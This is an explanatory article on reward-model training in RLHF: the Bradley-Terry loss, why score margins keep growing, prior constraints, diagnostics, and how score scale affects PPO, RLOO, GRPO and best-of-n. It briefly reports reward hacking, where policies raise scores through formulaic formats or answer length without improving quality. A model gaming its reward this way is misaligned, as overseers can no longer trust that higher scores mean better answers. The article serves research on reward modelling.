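# Keeping reward-model scores bounded during training: prior constraints and their effect on the trained policy

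## What does a reward model's score measure?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a widely used way to train a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers fit a second network, the reward model, to people's comparisons of answers, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is a single number, usually with no upper or lower limit. The reward model's usual training loss keeps falling as the gap between the better and the worse answer's scores widens, even after the model ranks them correctly. Scores can therefore become very large, and researchers have proposed several penalties and limits to hold them down. Whether such limits make sense depends on what the score measures.

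### From a comparison to a number

Skywork, which publishes open reward models, uses a small arithmetic problem as an example in the documentation for two of them. Jane has 12 apples, gives away 4, buys 1 more and splits what she has equally among herself and her two siblings. How many does each person get? One answer divides nine apples by three people and gets 3. The other is identical for the first two steps, then leaves Jane out, divides nine by two to get 4.5, and reports 4. Suppose a human labeller reads both and marks the correct one. The two answers and that mark form a preference pair, which doesn't include a grade for either answer or record how much better the winner was.

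A reward model is a function r(x, y), learned from many such pairs, that gives one number to answer y for prompt x. Developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with a small linear head. The head takes the network's internal state at the last token of the answer, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and returns a weighted sum. The size of the underlying model varies a lot. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) started from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and made a single pass over its human preference data, because longer training gave worse results. *OR Else* (2026) froze a one-billion-parameter Llama model and trained only the head, which was slightly deeper and had about a million parameters, on 8,000 pairs. Neither method limits the output to a fixed range, so a score can be 3, −40 or 10,000.

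Skywork trained both of its models, with 27 billion and 8 billion parameters, on the same collection of about 80,000 pairs. On the apple problem, the larger model gave 0.5625 to the correct answer and −8.5 to the wrong one. The smaller model gave 13.6875 and −9.1875. Both models rank the answers correctly, but their scores for the correct answer differ by about 13 points, and the gap between the two answers is 9.1 in the larger model and 22.9 in the smaller one.

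### The Bradley-Terry model

The link between scores and labels comes from a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a positive strength p, and a judge prefers item 1 to item 2 with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Practitioners write each strength as eʳ, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, so that r can be any number at all. The probability then simplifies to

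P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(Δ), with Δ = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) and σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)).

Here σ is the logistic function and Δ is the margin. In training, y₁ is the answer that the labeller preferred, and the developer adjusts the network's weights to make the observed labels as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(Δ), averaged over the pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences, which is accurate and takes some of the mystery out of it. A few invented scores show how the loss behaves:

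| Preferred answer, other answer | Margin Δ | Probability σ(Δ) | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2 | −1 | 0.27 | 1.313 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 2, 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 |
| 102, 101 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 |
| 6, 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.049 |

Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the predicted probability, because it multiplies both strengths by e¹⁰⁰ and the factor cancels. Multiplying both scores by 3 cubes the ratio of the strengths, from 2.7 to 1 up to 20 to 1, which raises the predicted probability. The common height of the scores for a prompt (their level) is therefore arbitrary, but the distance between them (their scale) determines how likely each label is predicted to be.

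The free constant can differ from one prompt to the next. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, write it as C(x), a number that depends only on the prompt and can be added to any reward model's scores without changing how well the model fits the preference data. A reward model could score every answer about apples around −4 and every answer about French grammar around 300, and the comparisons would not reveal the difference, since labellers only compare answers to the same prompt. We therefore can't tell which answer is better from a score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another. Scores from separate reward models are not directly comparable either. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the median or minimum over several models is meaningless if each has its own C(x). Reward models fitted to labels on single answers, such as toxic or not toxic, do not have this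 free constant.

Strictly, only the margin Δ between two scores is the log of the odds that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂. A single score is often described in the same way. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application of the method to summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model to predict the log odds that labellers would judge a summary the better one, then used that output as the reward. But a single score would be the log odds against an imaginary answer that scores zero, and the loss does not fix where zero lies. Anyone who wants the probability that an answer is correct, for instance to decide whether to show it to a user, needs a separate calibration step, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) advises.

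If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the margin between two answers' scores measures agreement among labellers. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) states the model's assumptions that every answer has a fixed utility for its prompt, and that a labeller drawn at random from the population picks an answer with probability proportional to that utility. The model predicts that 73 labellers in 100 will choose the higher-scoring answer when the margin is 1, and 95 when it is 3.

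On this reading, the apple scores imply strangely little disagreement. A margin of 9.1 means about one dissenting labeller in 8,600, and a margin of 22.9 means about one in 8.6 billion. Near-unanimity is a fair prediction because arithmetic has right answers, but people misclick more often than that. Also, 80,000 pairs are too few to distinguish odds of thousands to one from odds of billions to one. The data therefore support the order of the two answers much better than the size of the gap.

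### How policy training uses the score

In the usual pipeline, the developer now freezes the reward model and trains the language model, which is called the policy (π) in this role. The policy receives the apple problem and writes an answer, and the reward model scores that answer alone, so there is no second answer and no margin. Developers therefore fit the reward model to differences between scores but use it to score single answers. *Prior Constraints-based Reward Model Training for Aligning Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem its method addresses to this mismatch.

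Policy training seeks the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over training prompts and over the policy's own answers. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy shifts towards answers that the reference policy would rarely write. The KL coefficient β sets the price of moving away. An answer that has become twice as likely as it was under the reference policy contributes β × 0.69 to the penalty, whatever its score.

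The constant C(x) drops out here as well, because it adds the same amount to the objective whichever answer the policy writes. Rescaling the scores still affects training, because it multiplies them without changing the penalty.

Developers pursue the objective with several algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses an extra learned network to estimate how much better an answer did than expected, and clips the change in probability so that one batch of answers cannot change the policy much. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) needs no extra network because it samples several answers per prompt and compares each answer's score with the average of the others. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's mean score, divides by the group's standard deviation and clips as PPO does. Best-of-n selection draws n answers to a prompt and returns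 the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights.

Subtracting a group average removes C(x) exactly. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so shifting or stretching them doesn't change which response it picks. Best-of-n still moves the output away from the reference policy, but Eisenstein and colleagues cite log n − (n − 1)/n as an upper bound on the KL divergence, which is about 1.8 for n = 16.

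### What "growing scores" can mean

Complaints about growing reward scores can refer to quite separate events, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Sometimes all the scores for a prompt drift by the same amount, for example from (2, 1) to (102, 101). This changes their level but not the margins, the ranking or the policy's objective. The drift is mostly a nuisance for people who compare scores across prompts or reward models.

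Margins can also widen while the developer is training the reward model, for example when a pair of scores goes from (2, 1) to (6, 3). Prior constraints target this growth in scale. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a reward model that puts a large margin between two sampled answers that hardly differ. In their abstract, they describe uncontrolled scaling "during reinforcement learning", which is a little misleading because their constraint acts earlier, on the margins in reward-model training. The policy is then trained with the resulting reward model.

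The average score normally rises during policy training. Because the reward model is frozen, the rise comes from changes in the answers, not in the function r. The answers may be getting better, as the developer wants, or the policy may be reward hacking, which means raising the score without raising the quality it stands for. Eisenstein and colleagues found assistants that overused formulaic answer formats, and summarisers that wrote too much or too little depending on the reward. The training curve alone cannot distinguish improvement from reward hacking, so they used a larger reward model and a separately prompted language model as outside judges. A bound on margins would not distinguish the two by itself either.

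### Ranking accuracy

Developers mostly judge reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts a pair as correct when the sign of the reward model's score difference matches the sign of the true difference in quality. Multiplying the score difference by a positive constant doesn't change its sign, so a reward model whose margins all grow a hundredfold keeps exactly the same accuracy. If the preferred answer's score is listed first, (2, 1), (102, 101), (6, 3) and (0.001, 0) each count as one correct pair.

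In October 2024, Skywork reported 94.3 for its larger model and 93.1 for its smaller one on RewardBench, a common test of whether reward models order answers correctly. Those results give little reason to expect that one model's margin on the apple problem is two and a half times the other's. The successor benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, is harder, with scores about 20 points lower on average, but it also measures accuracy.

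Razin and colleagues instead study reward variance, which depends on the scale of the scores. It is the variance of the scores over the answers that the current policy writes, and it equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled answers. For a policy that writes each of two answers half the time, scores of (2, 1) and (102, 101) both give a variance of 0.25, while (6, 3) gives 2.25. Multiplying the scores by k multiplies the variance by k². Razin and colleagues therefore normalise scores before comparing reward models, so that the variance reflects how well a model separates answers rather than the scale of its scores. Their proofs also assume that scores lie in [−1, 1], which an ordinary linear head does not guarantee.

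### Two meanings of "prior"

If the labels determine the order of two answers but provide little information about how far apart their scores should be once the gap is wide, any limit on the gap has to come from a further assumption. A prior constraint is such an assumption, made before seeing the label and built into reward-model training. The word "prior" has two meanings in this literature that are easy to confuse.

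In statistics, a prior is a probability distribution over an unknown quantity. A prior over scores might be a bell curve centred on zero, under which a score of 2 is plausible and a score of 200 is not. The negative logarithm of this curve is proportional to the square of the score, up to an additive constant. Adding a squared penalty to the loss is therefore mathematically the same as adopting this prior, and a larger penalty weight λ corresponds to a narrower curve.

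*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives a small example of such a penalty outside reward-model training. It compares a software-engineering agent's attempts in pairs and fits a Bradley-Terry score to each attempt, with a squared penalty in the loss. It also re-centres the scores after every iteration, because only their relative values matter in later steps.

Zhou and colleagues use "prior" to mean outside knowledge about a particular pair of answers, and their method uses no distribution over scores. Before looking at the label, they measure how similar the two answers are, using either the ratio of their lengths or the cosine similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text's meaning). They then allow similar answers a smaller margin than dissimilar ones. The two apple answers are nearly equal in length and share two of their three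 steps, so they would almost certainly rank as very similar and be allowed only a small margin, although one is right and the other wrong.

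## Why do the scores grow during training?

Skywork's models scored the two apple answers 9.1 and 22.9 points apart, although a margin of 0.1 would have been enough to rank them correctly. Gaps this large arise because the slope of the Bradley-Terry loss becomes very shallow as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the margin.

### The gradient of the loss

The loss −log σ(Δ) is the same as log(1 + e^(−Δ)). Its derivative with respect to the margin is

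dL/dΔ = −e^(−Δ)/(1 + e^(−Δ)) = −1/(1 + e^Δ) = −σ(−Δ).

The quantity σ(−Δ) is the probability the reward model gives to the wrong answer winning. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and shrinks as the model becomes more confident. Because e^Δ is finite for every finite margin, σ(−Δ) stays above zero and the gradient stays negative. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so each step on a pair widens its margin, however wide it already is.

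| Margin Δ | Probability σ(Δ) | Loss | Gradient −σ(−Δ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | −0.119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | −0.018 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | −0.0003 |

Once the margin Δ exceeds about 4, the loss and the size of its gradient are both close to e^(−Δ), so each further point of margin divides them by about 2.7. Zhou and colleagues base their method on this gradient and correctly describe the ranking loss as widening margins "without constraint", but the gradient is more than 300 times smaller at a margin of 8 than at 2.

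The derivative of the loss with respect to the preferred answer's score is −σ(−Δ), and with respect to the other answer's score it is +σ(−Δ). These sum to zero, so the loss does not directly push the average of the two scores up or down. Any drift in that average during training comes from the weights the scores share, since an update that widens one margin can also raise or lower many scores together.

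### Logarithmic growth

It helps to treat a single margin as a free number first, with no network behind it, and to run gradient descent on it with small fixed steps. Let t be the number of steps multiplied by the step size. The margin then follows dΔ/dt = 1/(1 + e^Δ), and if it starts at zero the solution satisfies

Δ + e^Δ = t + 1.

Once the margin is more than a few points, e^Δ is much larger than Δ, so Δ is roughly the natural log of t. Reaching a margin of 2 takes t ≈ 8, a margin of 4 takes 58, a margin of 8 takes about 3,000, and a margin of 16 takes nearly nine million.

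By this arithmetic, the 22.9-point gap from Skywork's smaller model would need a t of more than eight billion, so updates on that pair alone can't have produced it. But the pairs share the network's weights, and a well-known result about logistic regression shows how updates on other pairs can give easy pairs very large margins.

Suppose the developer freezes the language model and trains only a linear head with weights w. The score is the dot product of w with h(x, y), the hidden state that the model passes to the head. The margin is the dot product of w with the difference between the two responses' hidden states, so training the head is ordinary logistic regression with these differences as inputs. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) defines data as linearly separable if some w gives every input the right sign, which here means that a single head ranks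 every training pair correctly.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied what gradient descent does in this case when the loss has no penalty on the weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the result as

w(t) = w* log t + O(log log t),

where w* is a fixed vector and the last term grows far more slowly than the first. The direction of w settles down, but its length increases forever, and the loss has no finite minimiser.

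The vector w* is the shortest one that gives every pair a margin of at least 1. Pairs that are hard to separate have a margin of exactly 1 under w*, so their margins grow as log t during training. If an easy pair has a margin of 10 under w*, its margin grows ten times as fast, even though its own gradient has practically vanished. This plausibly explains the apple problem, since updates on hard pairs lengthen w, which also increases the margins of pairs that the model learned to separate long ago.

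Training that makes the scores grow can also improve the ranking. Soudry and colleagues found that the direction of w approaches its limit extremely slowly. They offer this as an explanation of why it can help to continue training after the training error reaches zero, even while the validation loss is rising. Many directions rank all the training pairs correctly, and some generalise better than others. According to the survey, predictors that leave a wide gap around the decision boundary have better guarantees on new data. A developer who stops training as soon as the scores look too large may therefore lose some ranking accuracy.

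Logarithmic growth also depends on a fixed step size. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018) proved that gradient descent with a fixed step approaches the best direction at a rate of 1/log t. For linear models with an exponential loss, they showed that larger steps that compensate for the vanishing gradient improve this rate to log t/√t. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, also partly offsets the shrinking gradients shown in the table, because it divides each update by a running estimate of recent gradient sizes. Margins could therefore grow faster than log t under Adam. A learning rate that falls to zero by the end of training, which is also common, slows their growth.

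### When the best margin is finite

Statisticians knew about this problem long before reward models existed. If a chess player wins every game in a tournament, the Bradley-Terry model has no finite best estimate of that player's strength, because a higher strength always makes the results more probable. Butler and Whelan's *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes the same problem in terms of probabilities, which the fitted model can set to exactly 0 or 1.

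In 1957, L. R. Ford gave the condition for finite estimates, and *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) also credits Ernst Zermelo, who worked on the problem in 1929. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states the condition as a property of a graph, with a point for each item and an arrow from i to j if i has beaten j at least once. Finite estimates exist, and are unique once the level is fixed, exactly when a path of arrows leads from every item to every other item. The unbeaten chess player fails this condition because no arrow points to him. Linking all the items through comparisons isn't enough, because the condition also depends on which items won, so nobody can check it until the results are in.

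A typical preference dataset is far from meeting this condition. Each prompt has two answers and one label, so 80,000 pairs form 80,000 disconnected graphs, each with two points and one arrow. Because no arrows connect these graphs, the level of each prompt's scores is undetermined, which is the free constant C(x) again. The best margin within each pair is infinite because there is no return arrow. Collecting more pairs of the same kind only adds more disconnected graphs. Ranking four answers to each prompt doesn't help either if one judge produces a consistent order, because all the arrows then run from better to worse and none lead back.

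Repeated labels can supply the return arrow. Suppose ten annotators read the two apple answers and nine prefer the first. The total loss is −9 log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ), and its derivative is

−9σ(−Δ) + σ(Δ) = 10σ(Δ) − 9.

The gradient is zero when σ(Δ) = 0.9, so the best margin is ln 9, or about 2.2. At any larger margin, the gradient changes sign because the one dissenting label contributes more to it than the other nine combined. Overconfidence raises the average loss per label from 0.33 at the optimum to 0.42 at a margin of 4 and 0.80 at a margin of 8. In general, if a share p of annotators prefers the first answer, the best margin is ln(p/(1 − p)). If 99 in 100 prefer it, the best margin is 4.6. If all ten out of ten prefer it, the best margin is infinite again, although ten unanimous labels are weak evidence for odds of thousands to one.

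*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats the drift of predicted probabilities towards 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models. It adds a penalty that gives each pair a finite optimum and requires no extra labels.

### What slows the growth in practice

Ford's condition assumes that each answer's strength is estimated as a separate number. A reward model computes all its scores from one set of weights, so the margins can't vary independently. Suppose nine pairs with similar features favour the longer answer and a tenth favours the shorter one. If the model can't distinguish these pairs, it must give the longer answer about the same margin in all ten, and the best value is again ln 9. Shared weights can therefore make single labels on many pairs act somewhat like repeated labels on one pair. They also spread margin growth from one pair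 to others, as in the logistic regression result, so their net effect depends on how well the network can distinguish the pairs.

Conflicting labels can limit how far the scores grow. Suppose 90% of the pairs have a margin of 1 and the other 10% have a margin of −1, because of labelling errors or real disagreement. If all the scores are multiplied by k, the loss is lowest at k = ln 9. Increasing k further slightly lowers the loss on each pair ranked as labelled but raises it much more on each of the others. However, a large network that sees the same 10% many times can memorise them. Once it ranks every pair as labelled, the data are separable and a larger k always lowers the loss.

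The number of training passes therefore matters. In the first epoch (one pass through the data), each update uses pairs that are new to the model, and it still makes mistakes on them. From the second epoch onwards, the model can lower its loss by widening margins on pairs it has already learned. This may be why longer training made *Nemotron-Cascade*'s reward model worse, although other causes are possible. Zhou and colleagues trained for three epochs, saved the model after each one and kept the version that did best on a validation set.

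Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update. A simpler case, a penalty of ½λΔ² on a single margin Δ, illustrates its effect. The margin stops growing where σ(−Δ) = λΔ, which is at about 5.2 for λ = 0.001 and about 7.2 for λ = 0.0001. Even a weak penalty sets a fairly low limit, because the gradient that increases the margin shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. Weight decay acts on the weights, though, and the scores depend on them in a complicated way, so its usual settings don't translate into a known maximum margin.

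The claims above are inferred from the form of the loss. Neither Zhou and colleagues' experiments nor the measurements described next separate the effects of training length, label noise and weight decay, so the size of each effect is unknown.

### Where in the network the growth happens

In the logistic regression result, the head's weights must grow because everything else is frozen. Developers usually train the whole network, so the growth can occur elsewhere in the network. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured where it occurs in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*.

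They started from Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned each on UltraChat, a collection of dialogues. Their preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, which contains four answers per prompt written by a pool of 17 language models. They took 51,200 prompts, picked two of the four answers to each at random, and used scores from ArmoRM, an existing reward model, to decide which answer won. ArmoRM was therefore the gold reward model, the stand-in for true quality.

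ArmoRM always gives the same pair the same label, so relabelling would never produce a different one. Only the trained models' errors in predicting ArmoRM limit their margins. On the two unused answers to the training prompts, the four smaller models agreed with ArmoRM between 81% and 85% of the time.

To locate the growth, Hong and colleagues factor the margin into three parts:

Δ = ‖W‖ · ‖h(x, y₁) − h(x, y₂)‖ · cos ψ.

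W is the head's weight vector, and the double bars denote a vector's norm, or length. The middle factor is the distance between the two answers' hidden states, and ψ is the angle between W and the line joining them. The margin can widen only if W gets longer, the hidden states move further apart, or W aligns more closely with that line.

The head's norm hardly changed during training. Hong and colleagues trained four models (Llama-3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 3 billion) with four random seeds each. The standard random initialisation gives the head a norm of about 1, and all the norms they plot are between 0.980 and 1.005.

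They explain this with the head's gradient, whose size is σ(−Δ) multiplied by the distance between the hidden states. Early in training, σ(−Δ) is near 0.5, but the distance is small because a language model's hidden states lie in a narrow region. Later, the distance is large, but the margin Δ has grown, which reduces σ(−Δ). The gradient is therefore never large for long.

Their training settings suggest a simpler reason. With 128 pairs per batch, one epoch is 400 updates, and the learning rate for the 3-billion-parameter models was at most 0.000003. If they used an Adam-type optimiser, which moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per update, no weight in the head could move much more than 0.001. A typical head weight starts at about 0.02, so the head's norm would have stayed near 1 under almost any loss. But the rest of the network has billions of weights, and equally small changes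 to them can add up to a large change in the hidden states.

In the 3-billion-parameter models of both families, the average distance between a pair's hidden states and the spread of those distances rose over a single epoch, and the distribution developed a longer tail of very distant pairs. The hidden states move apart because the gradient pushes the preferred answer's hidden state along W and the other answer's in the opposite direction, with equal force σ(−Δ). The size of a pair's update also depends on how far apart its two hidden states already are, as *When Distance Distracts* (2025) shows.

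Some of this growth is learning. With a head norm of 1, the margin can't be larger than the distance between the hidden states, so a model that starts with nearly identical hidden states must separate them before it can rank anything confidently. The rising curve shows the source of the scores' scale but doesn't show when further separation stops being useful.

### Is the spread of norms the cause of overfitting?

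Hong and colleagues go further in their abstract, saying they show that "excessive dispersion of hidden state norms is the main source of over-optimization". They use over-optimisation to mean that, during reward-model training, accuracy keeps rising on the training pairs and on other answers of the same kind, but stalls or falls on new prompts or on answers from unfamiliar language models.

The claim is about how much the lengths of the hidden states vary, but Hong and colleagues track the distance between two hidden states during training. Two vectors of equal length can be far apart if they point in different directions. At a length of 92, an angle of 12.5 degrees puts them 20 apart. For the trained 3-billion-parameter Llama model, they plot lengths on an axis from 90.75 to 92.75, and for the Qwen model from 174 to 186. If those ranges cover most individual answers, the lengths of two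 Llama hidden states differ by at most 2, while the axis for distances in the same model runs to 50. Nearly all the distance would then come from differences in direction. Both model families rescale the hidden state just before the head, which may be why the lengths vary so little.

A 2% difference in a vector's norm changes the score by 2% if the direction stays the same. A difference that small seems unlikely to be the main cause of oversized scores, although a wider spread of norms might still be a useful sign that the model behaves differently on unfamiliar text.

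The evidence on generalisation is more solid, at least as a description. Hong and colleagues measured agreement with ArmoRM's ranking by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained with the plain loss, reached 0.705 on new prompts with answers from language models represented in the training data. On new prompts with answers from four language models absent from that data, τ dropped to 0.587. But this compares test sets at the end of training, and the drop could have several causes, including the limited variety of the training answers.

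To test the causal claim, they tried other losses:

- A loss with extra terms that push the preferred score up and the other score down did worse than the plain loss for all four models on all four test sets. Hong and colleagues expected it to increase the dispersion of norms and count the result as support. It also did worse on familiar prompts and answers, however, where over-optimisation in their sense should not hurt.
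- A loss that divides the margin by the overall size of the two scores, and so removes the benefit of making them larger, also did worse in all sixteen comparisons. On the simplest version of their hypothesis it should have helped. They conclude that the norm carries information that the reward model needs.
- A loss that stops widening the margin at a fixed value gave mixed results. On answers from unfamiliar models it slightly improved both Llama models and slightly worsened both Qwen models.

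The paper's remedy, a penalty on the sum of the scores in each batch, narrowed the range of norms and improved agreement with ArmoRM in nearly every comparison. Because one change produced both effects, the result shows only that they are associated. No run changed the spread of norms without changing the scores, and none compared that spread with another possible cause, such as label noise or lack of variety in the data. The hypothesis in the body of the paper is that growing variance in the norms is "a major cause", which is closer to what the experiments can support. The finding that the scale of the scores comes from the hidden states, not the head, doesn't depend on the stronger claim.

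### What to log

Developers can't detect this growth from ranking accuracy, so they have to record other quantities, preferably at regular intervals on a fixed set of held-out pairs.

The mean score shows drift in the level but little about scale, since scores of 2 and −2 have the same mean as scores of 20 and −20. The quantiles of the held-out margins show scale directly. The median describes the typical pair, and the 95th and 99th percentiles show the long tail that Hong and colleagues saw in the hidden-state distances. The lower quantiles matter as much, because a 5th percentile that moves from −1 to −8 means that the model is now very confident about pairs it ranks wrongly.

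Tracking the norm of the head, the norms of the hidden states and the distance between the two hidden states in each pair helps locate the growth. If the distance rises while the norms stay constant, the hidden states are pointing in increasingly different directions, and limiting their norms would do little. If the developer has frozen the language model, as in *OR Else*, only the head can grow, so its norm is the one to track.

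The most informative check compares predicted probability with observed agreement. The developer groups held-out pairs by the probability σ(Δ) that the model assigns to the answer it scores higher, then counts how often the label agrees. Suppose the model assigns about 0.99 in a group of 1,000 pairs, but the labels agree on only 870. The predicted margin is about 4.6, while the observed agreement corresponds to a margin of ln(870/130), or about 1.9, so the margins in this group are more than twice as large as they should be. This test needs only one label per pair because it pools many pairs, but estimating how divided people are over a particular pair requires several labels on that pair.

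A common fix is to multiply the score margin Δ by a factor k, chosen to minimise the held-out loss with σ(kΔ) as the predicted probability. If k is well below 1, the scores are too spread out. The rescaled margins give calibrated probabilities for pairs, at least on average, but a single score still needs its own calibration step.

Plotting held-out loss and held-out accuracy together helps separate a problem with the scale of the scores from a problem with the ranking. If the loss rises while accuracy holds steady or improves, the ranking is intact but the scores are larger than the evidence supports. Soudry and colleagues' result then gives a reason to continue training and rescale the scores afterwards. If both get worse, the ranking itself is deteriorating, and no choice of k will restore it.

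## What do oversized scores do to the policy trained on them?

Scores that are too large but correctly ordered can be harmless or can badly distort policy training, depending on the KL coefficient β and the algorithm. Some algorithms remove the scale of the scores before it affects the policy, while others leave it unchanged.

### The policy that maximises the objective

For a single prompt, leaving x out of the notation, the policy-training objective is

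Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))],

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Now define a distribution that reweights the reference policy by the exponential of the score:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z, and substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

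β log Z does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is π*.

Scores affect π* only through the ratio r/β. Multiplying every score by k therefore has the same effect as dividing β by k. If another epoch of reward-model training doubles all the margins and β stays the same, the KL penalty becomes half as strong relative to the scores. Doubling β then restores the earlier optimum exactly. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt changes Z but not π*.

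For any two answers Z cancels, which leaves

log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + Δ/β.

The optimal policy starts from the reference policy's odds and multiplies them by e^(Δ/β).

### Two equally likely answers

Suppose the reference policy assigns probability 1/2 to each of two answers. The table gives the optimal policy for several margins, with the KL divergence in nats (natural-log units).

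| Margin Δ | β | Probability of the higher-scoring answer | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| 9.1 | 1 | 0.9999 | 0.69 |

Tripling the margin at a fixed β makes the KL divergence about four and a half times as large, and tripling β as well returns it to its original value. A margin much above 6 makes little further difference, because the KL divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, when the policy starts from two equally likely answers.

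This low ceiling disappears on real prompts, which have an enormous number of possible answers. Suppose the reference policy writes a garbled answer once for every million times it writes a sensible one, and the reward model mistakenly scores the garbled answer higher. If the margin is 9.1, the gap between the two apple answers under Skywork's larger model, the optimal policy at β = 1 still writes the garbled answer less than 1% of the time. If the margin is 22.9, the gap under the smaller model, the optimal policy writes the garbled answer 8,600 times for every time it writes the sensible one. Both reward models make the same ranking error, but the larger margin overwhelms the KL penalty.

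However, training rarely reaches π*. Developers usually stop after a few epochs, and a policy that writes the garbled answer once in a million attempts probably won't sample it in such a short run. With β = 0.05, even a margin of 1 puts the optimal odds at nearly 500 million to 1, which no ordinary run approaches.

During training, multiplying the scores by k gives k times the gradient that the original scores would give if the KL coefficient were β/k instead of β. Plain gradient descent would therefore take steps k times as large, with a KL penalty k times weaker relative to the scores. Adam cancels most of the change in step size, but the penalty remains k times weaker relative to the scores.

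### Best-of-n and RLOO

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so even a nonlinear change to them leaves its output the same if it preserves the order within each prompt. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, whatever its margins. RAFT, which samples several answers to a prompt and fine-tunes the policy on the top-scoring one, is also insensitive to scale. Bounding the margins therefore helps with either method only if it changes the ranking.

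RLOO uses the sizes of the scores. Its comparison with the other answers in the group gives each answer an advantage, the number that determines how strongly an update raises or lowers the answer's probability. GRPO's advantages differ mainly in the division by the group's standard deviation. The table compares the two methods on four answers with invented scores, ignoring the KL penalty:

| Scores | RLOO advantages | GRPO advantages |
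| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | −2, −0.67, 0.67, 2 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 100, 101, 102, 103 | −2, −0.67, 0.67, 2 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0, 3, 6, 9 | −6, −2, 2, 6 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0, 1, 2, 30 | −11, −9.67, −8.33, 29 | −0.66, −0.58, −0.50, 1.73 |

Adding 100 to every score changes nothing in either method. Tripling the scores triples RLOO's advantages and leaves GRPO's unchanged.

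RLOO's reward also includes the KL penalty. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024), which brought RLOO to language-model alignment, defines the reward as r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Tripling the scores triples r(x, y) but not the penalty, as the formula for π* implies.

The documentation for Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer*, part of a widely used open-source training library, lists a default β of 0.05, with no clipping of rewards and no normalisation of advantages. An optional setting rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of 1. This stops oversized scores from inflating the step size, but it doesn't restore the balance between the score and the KL penalty. The trainer subtracts the penalty before it computes the advantages, so rescaling shrinks both by the same factor. If the scores are k times too large, the penalty remains k times too weak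 relative to them.

### GRPO

In GRPO, the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, so dividing the scores by their group's standard deviation rescales them but not the penalty. The resulting advantages don't depend on the scale of the scores, even if that scale differs from prompt to prompt. But eight answers whose scores all lie within 0.01 of each other then produce advantages as large as those of eight answers spread over ten points. Compared with training on the raw scores, the division in effect multiplies each prompt's β by its group's standard deviation. The penalty is therefore weakest, relative to the original scores, on prompts where the answers' scores barely differ.

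*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that with two answers per group, GRPO's division by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the score difference. Margins of 0.001 and 30 therefore give identical updates, and limiting the margin during reward-model training can affect the policy only by changing which answer scores higher. In larger groups, the division preserves the relative spacing of the scores. But if all the answers in a group are similar, a prior constraint that compresses their scores has little effect, because GRPO stretches them out again.

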